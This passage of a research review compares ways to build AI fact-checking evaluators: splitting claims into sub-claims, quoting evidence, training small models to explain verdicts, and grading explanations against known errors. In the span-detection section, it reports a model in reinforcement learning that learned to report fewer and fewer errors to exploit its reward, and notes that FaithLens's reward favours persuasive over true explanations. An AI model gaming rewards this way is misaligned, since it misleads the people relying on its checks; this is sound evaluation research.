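| + evidence from the source | 74.5 | 83.1 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 |

Splitting alone lowered the average by 0.8 points. Adding three-way labels brought it to 0.8 points above the baseline, and the full prompt was 2.29 points above.

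That last figure includes the effects of all three additions, not just quoting evidence. The evidence step accounts for only the final increment, about 1.5 points, and some of that gain may come from the check on combinations, which the same prompt introduces. The increment amounts to 35 more correct verdicts out of 2,400, on just 300 different claims. It was largest on LFQA, at 3.6 points, and slightly negative on TofuEval.

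The evidence step also helped standard models much more, raising their accuracy by 2.4 points after splitting had lowered it by 2.4. Reasoning models gained 0.5 points, but excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro, they lost accuracy as a group. The ablation therefore gives little sign that quoting the source improves reasoning models' verdicts. It also can't show whether quoting helps when the claim is not split, because no prompt asked for evidence without splitting.

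### Reading the reasoning by hand

Eliav and colleagues defined six measures of the reasoning itself. Two of the researchers applied these measures to replies from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on 20 claims from ClaimVerify and 20 from TofuEval. Each model received two prompts per claim, giving 160 replies. The paper's total of 200 also includes 40 outputs from a prompt that only splits claims. Each table cell gives the result for DeepSeek-R1 first and QwQ second.

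| Measure | What it records | Baseline | CLATTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Sub-claims per claim | 1.55, 1.67 | 2.97, 2.95 |
| Soundness | Share of sub-claims that follow from the claim | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Completeness | Share of claims whose sub-claims leave nothing out | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.95 |
| Attribution | Share of sub-claims with the right passage, or rightly with none | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.97, 0.98 |
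| Entailment | Share of sub-claims with the right label | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.99 |
| Aggregation | Share of verdicts that follow from the labels | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Aggregation was perfect with both prompts, so any wrong verdicts came from the sub-claims or their labels. Attribution rose the most, partly because the measure counts a missing passage as a failure and only the structured prompt requested one. Including the passage is still an improvement for a person who has to check the verdict.

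Better evidence did not always lead to more accurate labels. On the 20 ClaimVerify claims, DeepSeek-R1's attribution rose from 0.72 to 0.95, while the share of correct labels fell from 0.95 to 0.87. The sample is small, but the result fits the ablation, in which the evidence step helped reasoning models little.

### Why splitting often fails to help

Other researchers had already found that splitting alone does little for a strong evaluator. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports a test on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets from which Eliav and colleagues later took their three datasets. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and its cost from $107 to $212. Of seven specialised checkers, four improved with splitting and three got worse.

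One reason is that both experiments accepted a claim only if every sub-claim passed. Suppose an evaluator labels each sub-claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It will accept a fully supported claim with three parts only 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. If one of the three parts is unsupported, it will reject the claim about 95% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 91%, so splitting helps only if the evaluator scores below that on whole claims. Splitting makes each question easier, which helps a strong evaluator less, but every supported sub-claim is still a chance to reject the claim by mistake.

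*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) reports results that fit this reasoning, although it combines the scores with a softer rule, the harmonic mean. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a much stronger MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%.

Accuracy also depends on how well the text is split into sub-claims. Hu and colleagues found four kinds of fault in cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one: missing context, vague wording such as an unexplained "they", needless fragments, and changed meaning. When GPT-4o-mini checked long chatbot answers, FActScore's splitting produced 8.7 sub-claims per answer and lowered balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. Having a model find and repair the faults raised it to 67.0%.

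*CREDENCE* (2026) describes a related fault in FActScore-style splitting, which tends to weaken hedges and attributions. As a result, a source that supports the original claim may not support the sub-claims. The paper's method preserves names and reporting verbs, and it gave more reliable verdicts on a shared set-up with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Sub-claims may also need their own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on rumours from Twitter. People had labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and chosen the evidence for it.

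| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Sub-claims, each followed by all the evidence | 58.1 |
| The same, with correct labels | 58.7 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| The same, with correct labels | 62.7 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps when each sub-claim has closely matched evidence. But the 6-point gain appeared only when the prompt also contained the correct labels, which an evaluator would have to predict in real use. With matched evidence and no labels, the model did worse than when it judged the whole claim. On two other datasets, where each sub-claim came with all the evidence and no label, splitting lowered macro-F1 by 1.1 and 6.7 points.

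Splitting a claim into sub-questions may also duplicate what a reasoning model already does. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) combined sub-questions about numerical claims with test-time scaling (spending more computation on each answer, for example by sampling several lines of reasoning and choosing among them). The sub-questions lowered performance. Some led the reasoning into side issues, and the sampled attempts already covered different aspects of the claim.

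However, the benchmarks may understate the value of splitting. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), only a small fraction of LLM-AggreFact requires combining several pieces of evidence or checking a claim step by step. If most items can be settled by finding one matching sentence, an elaborate procedure can't improve accuracy much. The system in *GauntletScore* (2026) breaks each claim into parts, gives each part to more than one independent reader, and matches the best published checkers on this collection. Splitting is therefore compatible with top results, but a comparison of whole systems doesn't isolate its effect.

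### Splitting the answer or the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* seems to contradict CLATTER more directly. It compares a prompt that splits the answer into sub-claims with a "holistic" prompt that forbids splitting and lists criteria such as correctness and completeness. A third prompt splits the reference text instead and checks whether the answer covers each part. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on 400 answers per dataset, with the average number of tokens per call (input and output) in brackets.

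| Dataset | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 97.8% (285) | 96.8% (292) | 97.3% (286) |
| ASQA | 56.5% (475) | 72.0% (410) | 93.3% (526) |
| QAMPARI | 92.8% (676) | 99.8% (420) | 99.5% (701) |

On ASQA, splitting the answer did worse than the holistic prompt for all four judges tested, by 7 to 16 points. But answers in ASQA are marked down for omissions. For example, one reference gives the date when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began and a later date for its arch. An answer with only the first date is labelled partially supported, though nothing in it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 called this answer supported after splitting it, because the missing date doesn't appear in a list of what the answer contains.

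That verdict is right for a fact-checker that only checks whether the source supports the text. The more relevant dataset is TruthfulQA, where the bad answers contradict the reference. There, splitting the answer made every judge 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than the holistic prompt did, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

A small check supports this reading. The study's author relabelled 60 answers by a standard closer to factual correctness and accepted nine ASQA answers originally labelled partial. With the new labels, splitting the answer ranked first for all three judges tested and splitting the reference ranked last. However, splitting the answer beat the holistic prompt by only one or two answers, and one person supplied all the labels.

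Unlike CLATTER's, the prompts also ask for the verdict before the rationale, so the request for a list of sub-claims can affect the verdict but the written list can't. The study therefore measures the effect of requesting sub-claims, while CLATTER measures the effect of reasoning through them before deciding. On 50 ASQA answers, adding only the splitting prompt's list fields to the holistic prompt lowered its score from 88% to 80% with Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% with GPT-4.1.

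### Measuring how much is wrong

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, found a clearer advantage for splitting, but on a different task. They took 100 questions with reference answers and produced five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version moves the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, and the last has the colonies escaping Spanish rule. A good evaluator's scores should fall steadily as the level of error rises, so the correlation between the two should be close to −1.

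A direct judge read the answer and the reference, wrote feedback, and gave a score from 1 to 5. The alternative used a language model to split the texts into claims, then labeled the claims with a small entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. With Llama 3.3 70B in both setups, the correlation was −0.74 for the direct judge and −0.83 for splitting plus entailment. RAGAS, an existing tool that also splits answers into claims, reached −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini.

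These figures don't show that splitting detects errors better. Each version of an answer has more altered facts than the one before, which particularly suits a method that counts facts. Such a method can also give finer scores than a judge limited to five whole numbers. The two set-ups also differ in who does the labelling, not just in whether they use a split. The experiments include no reasoning models, and they are older than the 2026 paper's date suggests, since it repeats those of a 2025 workshop paper.

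The next table sets the three designs side by side.

| | Eliav and colleagues | *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges* | Gharsallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model writes the sub-claims | Before the verdict | After the verdict | In a separate step |
| What should lower the score | Any unsupported content | Unsupported or missing content | More altered facts |
| Evaluator without splitting | Reasons freely, then answers yes or no | Gives a verdict, then a rationale | Writes feedback, then scores from 1 to 5 |
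| Effect of splitting | −0.8 points alone, +2.3 with labels and evidence | −15.5 to +3.3 points | Correlation improves from −0.74 to −0.83 |

Much of the conflict between findings comes from comparing different tasks. Splitting an answer into parts works well for measuring how much of it is wrong, but poorly for finding omissions. When the task is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a source supports a claim, splitting usually changes accuracy by at most a few points in either direction, depending on the evaluator and how well it splits.

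### The cost in tokens

Eliav and colleagues say that CLATTER uses significantly more tokens than the baseline, but they give no figure. CLATTER needs only one call per claim, whereas the *MiniCheck* test made a separate call for each sub-claim, which roughly doubled the cost of using GPT-4.

Within a single call, token use depends on how much there is to list. Splitting the answer used 8 to 28 fewer tokens per call than the holistic prompt on TruthfulQA, where answers are short, but 65 to 81 more on ASQA and 176 to 293 more on QAMPARI, where answers can name ten or more items. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic prompt on ASQA and 63% to 69% more on QAMPARI. Splitting both texts used more than twice as many tokens as the holistic prompt on QAMPARI and was no more accurate.

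## Evaluators trained to explain their verdicts

Prompting a large model to split claims, quote passages and explain errors gets expensive when there are millions of claims to check, so the alternative is to train a small model for this one task. The first of these models returned only a label, but later ones also learned to write reasoning or an explanation, which gives another way to test whether a rationale improves the verdict.

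### Models that return only a label

*MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic errors. A 770-million-parameter model trained on these examples matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. A later 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 35,000 examples. *FactCG* (2025) trains even smaller classifiers and adds "multi-hop" examples, in which the evidence for a claim is spread over several passages. Leaving these examples out lowered one classifier's average score by 1.9 points.

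### Reasoning that helps only in training

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, trained a model called ClearCheck that can answer with or without reasoning. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had the much larger Llama 3.1 405B write two answers to each of about 82,000 training examples, one a bare label and the other a chain of thought ending in a label. They trained ClearCheck on both, weighted equally, and trained a second model on the bare labels alone for comparison.

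| Trained on | Answers with | Macro-F1, original labels | Macro-F1, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and reasoning | Reasoning, then label | 73.6 | 83.8 |
| Labels and reasoning | Label only | 73.6 | 83.8 |
| Labels only | Label only | 71.5 | 80.9 |

ClearCheck did equally well whether or not it wrote out its reasoning, but training on written reasoning raised its score by 2 to 3 points. This comparison between the versions trained with and without reasoning is the cleanest available for trained evaluators, because both shared the same base model, claims and teacher. However, each version was trained only once, and the one trained on reasoning also saw far more text. If the result holds up, an operator could run ClearCheck in label-only mode to save compute and request reasoning only for the claims it flags, although the second verdict might differ from the first.

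The two score columns differ because Seo and colleagues also corrected the test set. Of 1,749 claims, they found 117 with a wrong label, which they fixed, and 159 that were ambiguous, which they removed. MiniCheck then dropped from second to fifth place among nine evaluators. People inspected only claims on which at least one of four large models had disagreed with the label, so the corrections could only move labels towards those models' verdicts.

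### How FaithLens learns to explain

ClearCheck is trained only to imitate the larger model. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to train for good explanations directly in *FaithLens*. FaithLens also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. It writes a chain of thought, then an explanation for the user, and finally its verdict, so the explanation can influence the verdict.

The training claims are the public ones used for FactCG, which have labels but no explanations. Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, write a chain of thought, an explanation and a label for 35,554 of them. Three filters then removed two thirds of these examples:

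1. The label filter removes an example if DeepSeek's label differs from the dataset's. It removed 14,258.
2. The explanation filter measures how probable the untrained Llama model finds the correct label, first with only the source, claim and chain of thought, and then with the explanation added. It keeps the example only if the explanation makes the correct label more probable. It removed 4,363.
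3. The diversity filter sorts the examples into ten clusters and picks the most central one from each. It keeps a candidate only if showing it to Llama as a worked example makes the correct label more probable for at least five of those ten. It removed 5,004.

DeepSeek disagreed with 40% of the training labels, far more than expected from its macro-F1 of 84.4 on the later test. Some of the claims come from ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models, and some labels may be wrong. The label filter removes both hard and mislabelled examples.

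Fine-tuning then trained the model to reproduce the remaining 11,929 answers. The final stage was reinforcement learning on another 16,714 claims. The model writes seven answers to each claim, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The score is the sum of three rewards, each of which is 0 or 1:

R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

R_pred is 1 if the verdict is correct, and R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout. R_exp is 1 if a weaker model, the original Llama 3.1 8B, reaches the correct label after reading the source, the claim and the explanation. Si and colleagues chose a weak reader because a strong one can reach the correct label despite a bad explanation. When they used DeepSeek as the reader instead, the rated quality of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5.

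Other evaluators that explain their verdicts have no such reward. The rewards for the detector in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), for example, cover only format, verdict, error type and brevity.

### What the weak reader rewards

R_exp rewards an explanation for persuading a weak reader of the correct label, without checking the stated reason against the source. Alpaca-13B falsely stated that the article never mentioned Mary Berry's announcement, but this explanation might well have earned the reward because the summary did contain an error. The reward therefore trains evaluators to give plausible explanations, and correct ones only to the extent that they are more persuasive.

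An explanation could also earn the reward by stating the verdict. If every explanation ends with the verdict and the weak reader always adopts it, R_exp equals R_pred and the total becomes 2R_pred + R_format. The training method rescales the scores within each group of seven answers, so doubling R_pred changes nothing as long as all seven have the right layout. The explanation reward can therefore teach the model something new only when the reader rejects or misinterprets the explanation, or when the explanation points to a different label from the verdict.

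FaithLens states its verdicts in its explanations. In one published example, the claim is that two US laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, both prohibit deceptive advertising, but the source never mentions the Lanham Act. FaithLens explains this correctly, then concludes in its last two sentences that the claim is not fully supported. Si and colleagues report no test in which they deleted such sentences before showing the explanation to the weak reader.

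### What each part of the training contributes

The ablation suggests that the reward did more than duplicate R_pred. In the table, each row below the first shows the results with one part of the training removed. Rated quality is the average of GPT-4.1's scores for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, out of 100.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
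| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | 79.1 | none |

Removing the explanation reward lowered rated quality by 5.7 points but macro-F1 by only 0.7. The test has about 1,260 claims, so each macro-F1 score has a margin of error of roughly two points, and a difference of 0.7 could easily be chance. The gain in macro-F1 also disappeared when a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the weak reader. FaithLens then scored 85.3, slightly less than with no explanation reward, while rated quality was still 88.4. The reward seems to improve how the explanations read without reliably improving the verdicts.

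The 7.3-point gain from the first row to the last has several causes, not just explanations, because the label-only model learned from all 52,000 claims without filtering and had no reinforcement learning.

Si and colleagues ran a closer comparison at the fine-tuning stage, on the same filtered examples. Training on both the chain of thought and the explanation, a short justification for the user, gave a macro-F1 of 82.6. Training on the chain of thought alone gave 81.2, and training on the explanation alone gave 75.8, so the chain of thought helped much more than the explanation. They did not train a label-only model on the filtered examples, which would have shown how much the two together improve the score.

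### Accuracy on twelve tasks

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Its average macro-F1 was 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, 80.7 for MiniCheck, 80.1 for ClearCheck and 78.2 for FactCG.

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 perform about equally well. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the tasks and FaithLens on four, with a tie on HoVer. The large models had no worked examples in their prompts. Adding some raised GPT-4o's score from 76.1 to 82.5 and that of the reasoning model o1 from 76.8 to 85.1, but GPT-5.2 was not tested with examples.

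The lead over MiniCheck and ClearCheck is harder to interpret. Si and colleagues state that they used the cleaned test set and copied scores from Seo and colleagues where available. But Si and colleagues' scores for the older evaluators are close to the published scores on the original labels and well below those on the cleaned labels. Each cell below gives the score on the eleven datasets, then the score on HoVer.

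| Evaluator | In Si and colleagues | In Seo and colleagues, original labels | In Seo and colleagues, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 81.2, 74.9 | 81.6, 75.2 | 86.7, 76.8 |
| ClearCheck, reasoning first | 80.1, 80.3 | 80.8, 81.3 | 87.1, 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3, 73.6 | 76.8, 73.2 | 85.0, 78.2 |
| FaithLens | 86.8, 82.9 | | |

(The first column averages the eleven datasets, while Seo and colleagues seem to have pooled their claims, which can shift a score by a point or two.)

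If FaithLens was the only one of these four scored on cleaned labels, ClearCheck is about as accurate as FaithLens, and MiniCheck trails it mainly on HoVer. But Si and colleagues also ran MiniCheck and ClearCheck on lightly reworded claims and got almost the same scores as before, 80.6 and 80.1, which counts against this explanation. Until someone reruns all of these models on the same labels, FaithLens's 5.7-point lead over MiniCheck is weak evidence that learning to explain makes an evaluator more accurate.

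Si and colleagues also asked large models to write an explanation before the verdict and report little to no effect on accuracy. For the five models they ran themselves with both prompts, the change ranged from a 1.0-point gain for GPT-4.1 to a 2.2-point loss for DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. Both prompts already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the test measures only the effect of adding an explanation to that reasoning. The result matches PRIMEAPE, where adding a rationale to joint calls had no effect on the reliable judges.

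### Rating the explanations

GPT-4.1 rated explanations only for claims that the evaluator had judged correctly, and was told this in its prompt. The ratings therefore leave out explanations of wrong verdicts, which are the most likely to mislead a user. None of the three criteria covers whether the explanation is true. GPT-4.1 saw the source and could have marked down an invented quotation, but its instructions didn't require it to look for one.

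By this measure, FaithLens (90.4) scored slightly higher than its teacher DeepSeek-V3.2-Think (90.0) but lower than GPT-5.2 (94.4). ClearCheck scored 77.3, but it writes no explanation for users, so GPT-4.1 rated its chain of thought instead. FaithLens's own chain of thought scored 75.5, which suggests that a separate explanation makes the answer easier to read. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5-mini as the rater left FaithLens's average unchanged.

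Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 claims, ten from each dataset, and decided by majority vote.

| | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

The students found FaithLens more informative and helpful, but GPT-4o somewhat more readable. The definition of informativeness favours long answers, since it includes detail beyond what the verdict needs. On the Lanham Act claim, FaithLens wrote about 140 words, while o1 made the same point in 37. The students rated general qualities and did not use the explanations to catch errors, so their votes do not show that FaithLens makes checking faster or more accurate.

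### Running costs

The stronger case for a trained evaluator is its price. Si and colleagues calculated the cost of checking about 1,200 claims.

| Evaluator | Cost |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $7.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.30 |
| o1 | $140.60 |

FaithLens's ten cents covers renting a processor at $0.80 an hour, but not training or the processor's idle time between requests. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the chain of thought and the explanation make FaithLens slower than a label-only model of the same size, but they don't measure by how much.

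An operator can also save money by generating explanations less often. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different models. The software first uses a small classifier to skip requests that need no fact-checking, such as creative writing, which removes 40% to 60% of all requests. A second classifier marks the unsupported words in responses to the remaining requests, and an explanation step follows.

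### Training evaluators to locate errors

A persuasive explanation may point to the wrong part of the text. Other researchers therefore train evaluators to mark unsupported passages and reward them for marking the right ones. Most use RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries, answers and data descriptions in which people have marked every unsupported passage. The usual score, span F1, combines precision and recall over marked characters instead of whole texts.

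Prompting small models to reason, without further training, did little to help them detect hallucinated spans. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, found that reasoning before answering moved Qwen2.5-7B's span F1 from 16.0 to 16.2 and lowered the 14B version's from 29.4 to 27.3. Training raised the 7B model's score much more, to 50.1 after fine-tuning on marked passages without reasoning and to 55.9 after reinforcement learning with reasoning. Because the two training methods also differed, the higher score can't be credited to reasoning alone. GPT-5, which wasn't trained for the task, scored only 42.2 because it marked far too much text.

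This reward was also easy to exploit. An empty list earns the full reward for a text without errors, but for a text with errors the model has to mark almost exactly the right characters to earn as much. In an early version, the model learned to report fewer and fewer errors. Su and colleagues countered this by halving the weight of error-free texts in training.

More recent training has improved localisation while barely improving the verdict. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B evaluator with hints from a larger model. The larger model gave hints after attempts in which the evaluator marked the wrong passages, but some were withheld at random so that the evaluator would not come to depend on them. They also reduced the reward for each extra round of hints, since reinforcement learning tends to make reasoning longer without making it more accurate. Span F1 rose from 58.7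 after fine-tuning to 63.3 after this training, while F1 for detecting whether a response contained any error went from 84.7 to 84.8.

A model can do fairly well at localisation without reasoning. LettuceDetect-Large, a classifier that labels each word or word fragment directly, reached a span F1 of 58.9, about the same as the 58.3 of Su and colleagues' 14B reasoning model.

Quoting the source may be the more useful part of the reasoning. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *RLSeek* that wrong predictions tended to come with reasoning that quoted nothing from the source. This alone is weak evidence that quoting helps, since an evaluator may quote less when a claim is hard to check. But when the researchers trained a model to quote a relevant passage at every checking step, its localisation improved consistently on two datasets. Asking reasoning models for evidence raised accuracy by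 only half a point in Eliav and colleagues' ablation, so quoting may help more when a model learns it in training.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained evaluators with and without a chain of thought. The one without was better at detecting whether a response contained an error, with an F1 of 80.5 against 74.3. However, it learned from human labels, whereas the one with a chain of thought started from its own sampled reasoning and then trained on errors generated by another copy of the model. The paper also lists RAG-HAT, an earlier evaluator that learned to write explanations from GPT-4 Turbo's and had an F1 of 78.0. A Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to mark passages without explaining them reached 78.9.

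## Explanations graded against known errors

To check whether an evaluator's explanation names the real error in a text, researchers have to compare it with an error they already know about, either because they planted it or because an expert described it. High ratings for helpfulness or readability are not enough, because an explanation can receive them and still miss the error.

### Right for the wrong reasons

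Laban and colleagues did this in 2023 with the 125 erroneous sentences from their FactCC prompt comparison. When a model rejected one of them, an annotator put its explanation into one of five classes:

- Entirely correct: the whole explanation describes a real error.
- Partially correct: it names a real error but adds something false or irrelevant. Claude 1.3 noticed that the summary called Mary Berry "he", but it also objected to the statement that Berry cited loyalty to the BBC, which is in the article.
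- No explanation: the model returned only a label.
- Unrelated: the output is about something else, or is a new summary.
- Incorrect: nothing that the explanation objects to is actually wrong.

Two annotators graded more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models, in random order and without knowing which model had written them. Roughly 200 explanations received more than one grade, and the annotators' agreement on these was 0.72 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nine of the 16 models gave an entirely correct explanation less than 10% of the time. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard did so more than half the time.

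Laban and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 labelled summaries 5% to 10% more accurately than Claude 1.3, yet it gave almost half as many correct explanations. They call such models "right for the wrong reasons", meaning that the verdict matches the human label but the stated reason wouldn't justify it. This happens easily because a label has only two values and is much more likely to be right by luck than an explanation, which has to pick out one detail among many.

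The two results cover different sets of summaries, though. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-3.5 accepted 87% of the correct summaries and Claude 1.3 only 72%, which accounts for GPT-3.5's entire accuracy lead. Annotators graded explanations only for the erroneous summaries. Claude flagged more of these, 84% against 78%, but that six-point gap is far too small to explain the nearly twofold difference in correct explanations.

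Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. Davinci-003 explained 24% of its verdicts correctly and MPT-7B-Chat 21%. When Davinci-003 failed, it usually gave no explanation, while MPT-7B-Chat was more likely to give a false one, which is worse for a reader who trusts it.

A further test suggests that even GPT-4 often detected that a summary was wrong without identifying how. Laban and colleagues gave models only summaries that contained errors, asked whether each had one particular type of error, such as a swapped date, and told them to ignore all other types. A fifth of the summaries had that type, so a model that always answered yes would have had 20% precision. GPT-4's precision was 31% for dates and between 20% and 24% for the other four types.

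### Comparing models with linguists

The errors in TofuEval were made by models summarising long interviews and council meetings, unlike the swapped words in FactCC. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, had professional linguists label every summary sentence and explain each error they found. For example, one summary stated that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, and the linguist pointed out that this was a guest's opinion.

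For each of six models, Tang and colleagues sampled 20 sentences that both the model and a linguist had flagged. Three of the researchers voted on whether the model's explanation matched the linguist's. The explanations matched in 80% of cases for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5, and 40% to 60% for the four open models. With only 20 explanations per model, the 95% interval for GPT-4 is about 58% to 92%, and the differences among the other five models could easily be due to chance.

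The sample excludes every error the model missed, so these rates don't measure what share of all errors a model can find and explain. The sample came from sentences about a document's main topics. On those sentences, GPT-4's balanced accuracy with a label-only prompt was only 64.9% for the interviews and 67.5% for the council meetings.

A model's explanation could also differ from the linguist's and still be valid. To check how often this might happen, Tang and colleagues compared two linguists' explanations for sentences both had independently flagged. The explanations were equivalent more than 95% of the time. DeFacto's annotators chose matching evidence sentences less than half the time. The datasets differ, but people seem to agree much more on what is wrong with a sentence than on which passage proves it, which makes explanations easier to grade than quotations.

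Asking for an explanation made the weaker models' labels less repeatable. Tang and colleagues ran each prompt three times. On the interviews, GPT-3.5's agreement across runs fell from a kappa of 0.57 to 0.44 when it also had to explain its label, while GPT-4's stayed near 0.96.

### Planting an error by replacing one phrase

*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) counts missed errors as well as badly explained ones. It starts from a summary that people have already checked against its source. GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus then proposes six edits, each with the exact words to replace, the new words, and one or two sentences explaining why the result is wrong. The rest of the summary stays the same, and the explanation becomes the reference for grading other models.

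The prompt bans swapped names, dates and numbers, as well as negations and antonyms, because evaluators spot these too easily. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered out any edits that still changed a date or number or used an antonym. Replacing a phrase gave subtler errors than rewriting the whole summary. In a pilot, annotators checked whether each edit changed only one thing, created a real error, was not trivial and came with a good explanation. Claude 3 Opus's edits passed all four checks 49% of the time when it replaced a phrase and 30% of the time when it rewrote the summary.

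The benchmark has 2,121 erroneous summaries and 2,120 correct ones, from ten domains including news and sales calls. A few of the summaries labeled erroneous may be correct. In the pilot, 6% to 8% of the two models' otherwise well-controlled replacements left the summary consistent with its source, and the only filter Thorat and colleagues describe for the full benchmark removes trivial edits.

### The joint score

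An evaluator first answers whether the summary is consistent with the document and, if not, explains why. For each erroneous summary *i*, let *d*ᵢ be 1 if the evaluator flags it and 0 if not. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 for an entirely correct explanation, 0.5 for a partially correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The joint score is the average of *d*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ over all *N* erroneous summaries:

J = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ*e*ᵢ = D × E

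The joint score is D × E, where D is the share of erroneous summaries a model flags and E is the average score of its explanations for those summaries. Claude 3 Opus flags 67% and its explanations average 0.733, which gives a joint score of 0.49, the highest of more than 20 models. Llama 3.1 8B flags more of the erroneous summaries, 87.2%, but its explanations average only 0.309, so its joint score is 0.27.

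In the table, the share of correct summaries flagged is calculated from the published accuracy on the whole benchmark. The last column shows results from a second prompt, in which the model is told that the summary contains an error and only has to explain it.

| Model | Errors flagged | Correct summaries flagged | Explanation score | Joint score | Explanation score when told of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
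| Claude 3 Opus | 67.0% | 25.0% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 25.9% | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.1% | 5.1% | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 79.8% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7% | 2.5% | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Llama 3.1 8B also flagged 80% of the correct summaries, so its high detection rate mostly reflects a tendency to flag most summaries. The joint score leaves out the correct summaries and so doesn't penalize false alarms. It reflects this tendency only indirectly, through the model's poor explanations.

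The explanation scores are hard to compare across models, since each model explains only the summaries it flags. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the highest score in the table, but it flagged fewer than half of the errors, presumably the more obvious ones. When it had to explain all of them, its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.65, slightly below Claude 3 Opus's. Mistral 7B missed nearly 90% of the errors but scored 0.49 when told that each summary contained one, so its low joint score is largely due to how rarely it flags anything.

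A model's explanation may point to the right place even if the model can't recognise the error. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 open models pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in only one of the notes. Models often flagged both notes. In most of these cases, the evidence the model cited from the erroneous note overlapped with the wrong sentence. For example, if that sentence names the wrong bacterium, the model may object to whichever bacterium the note names. Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes of a pair right less often than random guessing would.

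These notes have no source document, so they test medical knowledge. But the same problem could affect any benchmark that grades explanations only on texts that contain errors. Thorat and colleagues have the original version of every altered summary, so they could credit an explanation only if the evaluator also accepts the original.

### Four kinds of bad explanation

Thorat and colleagues sorted 350 explanations that they had graded as wrong or only partially correct. The examples in the table are invented, for a case where the only error in the Apollo 11 summary is Armstrong's age.

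| Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the wrong part of the text | 45.4% | The article does not say that the two men landed on the Moon. |
| Names the error but adds something irrelevant | 28.9% | Armstrong was 38, not 39. The summary should also describe the rocket. |
| Treats an omission as an error | 15.4% | The summary leaves out that Armstrong was the first man on the Moon. |
| Vague or incomplete | 10.3% | The summary is inaccurate about the astronauts. |

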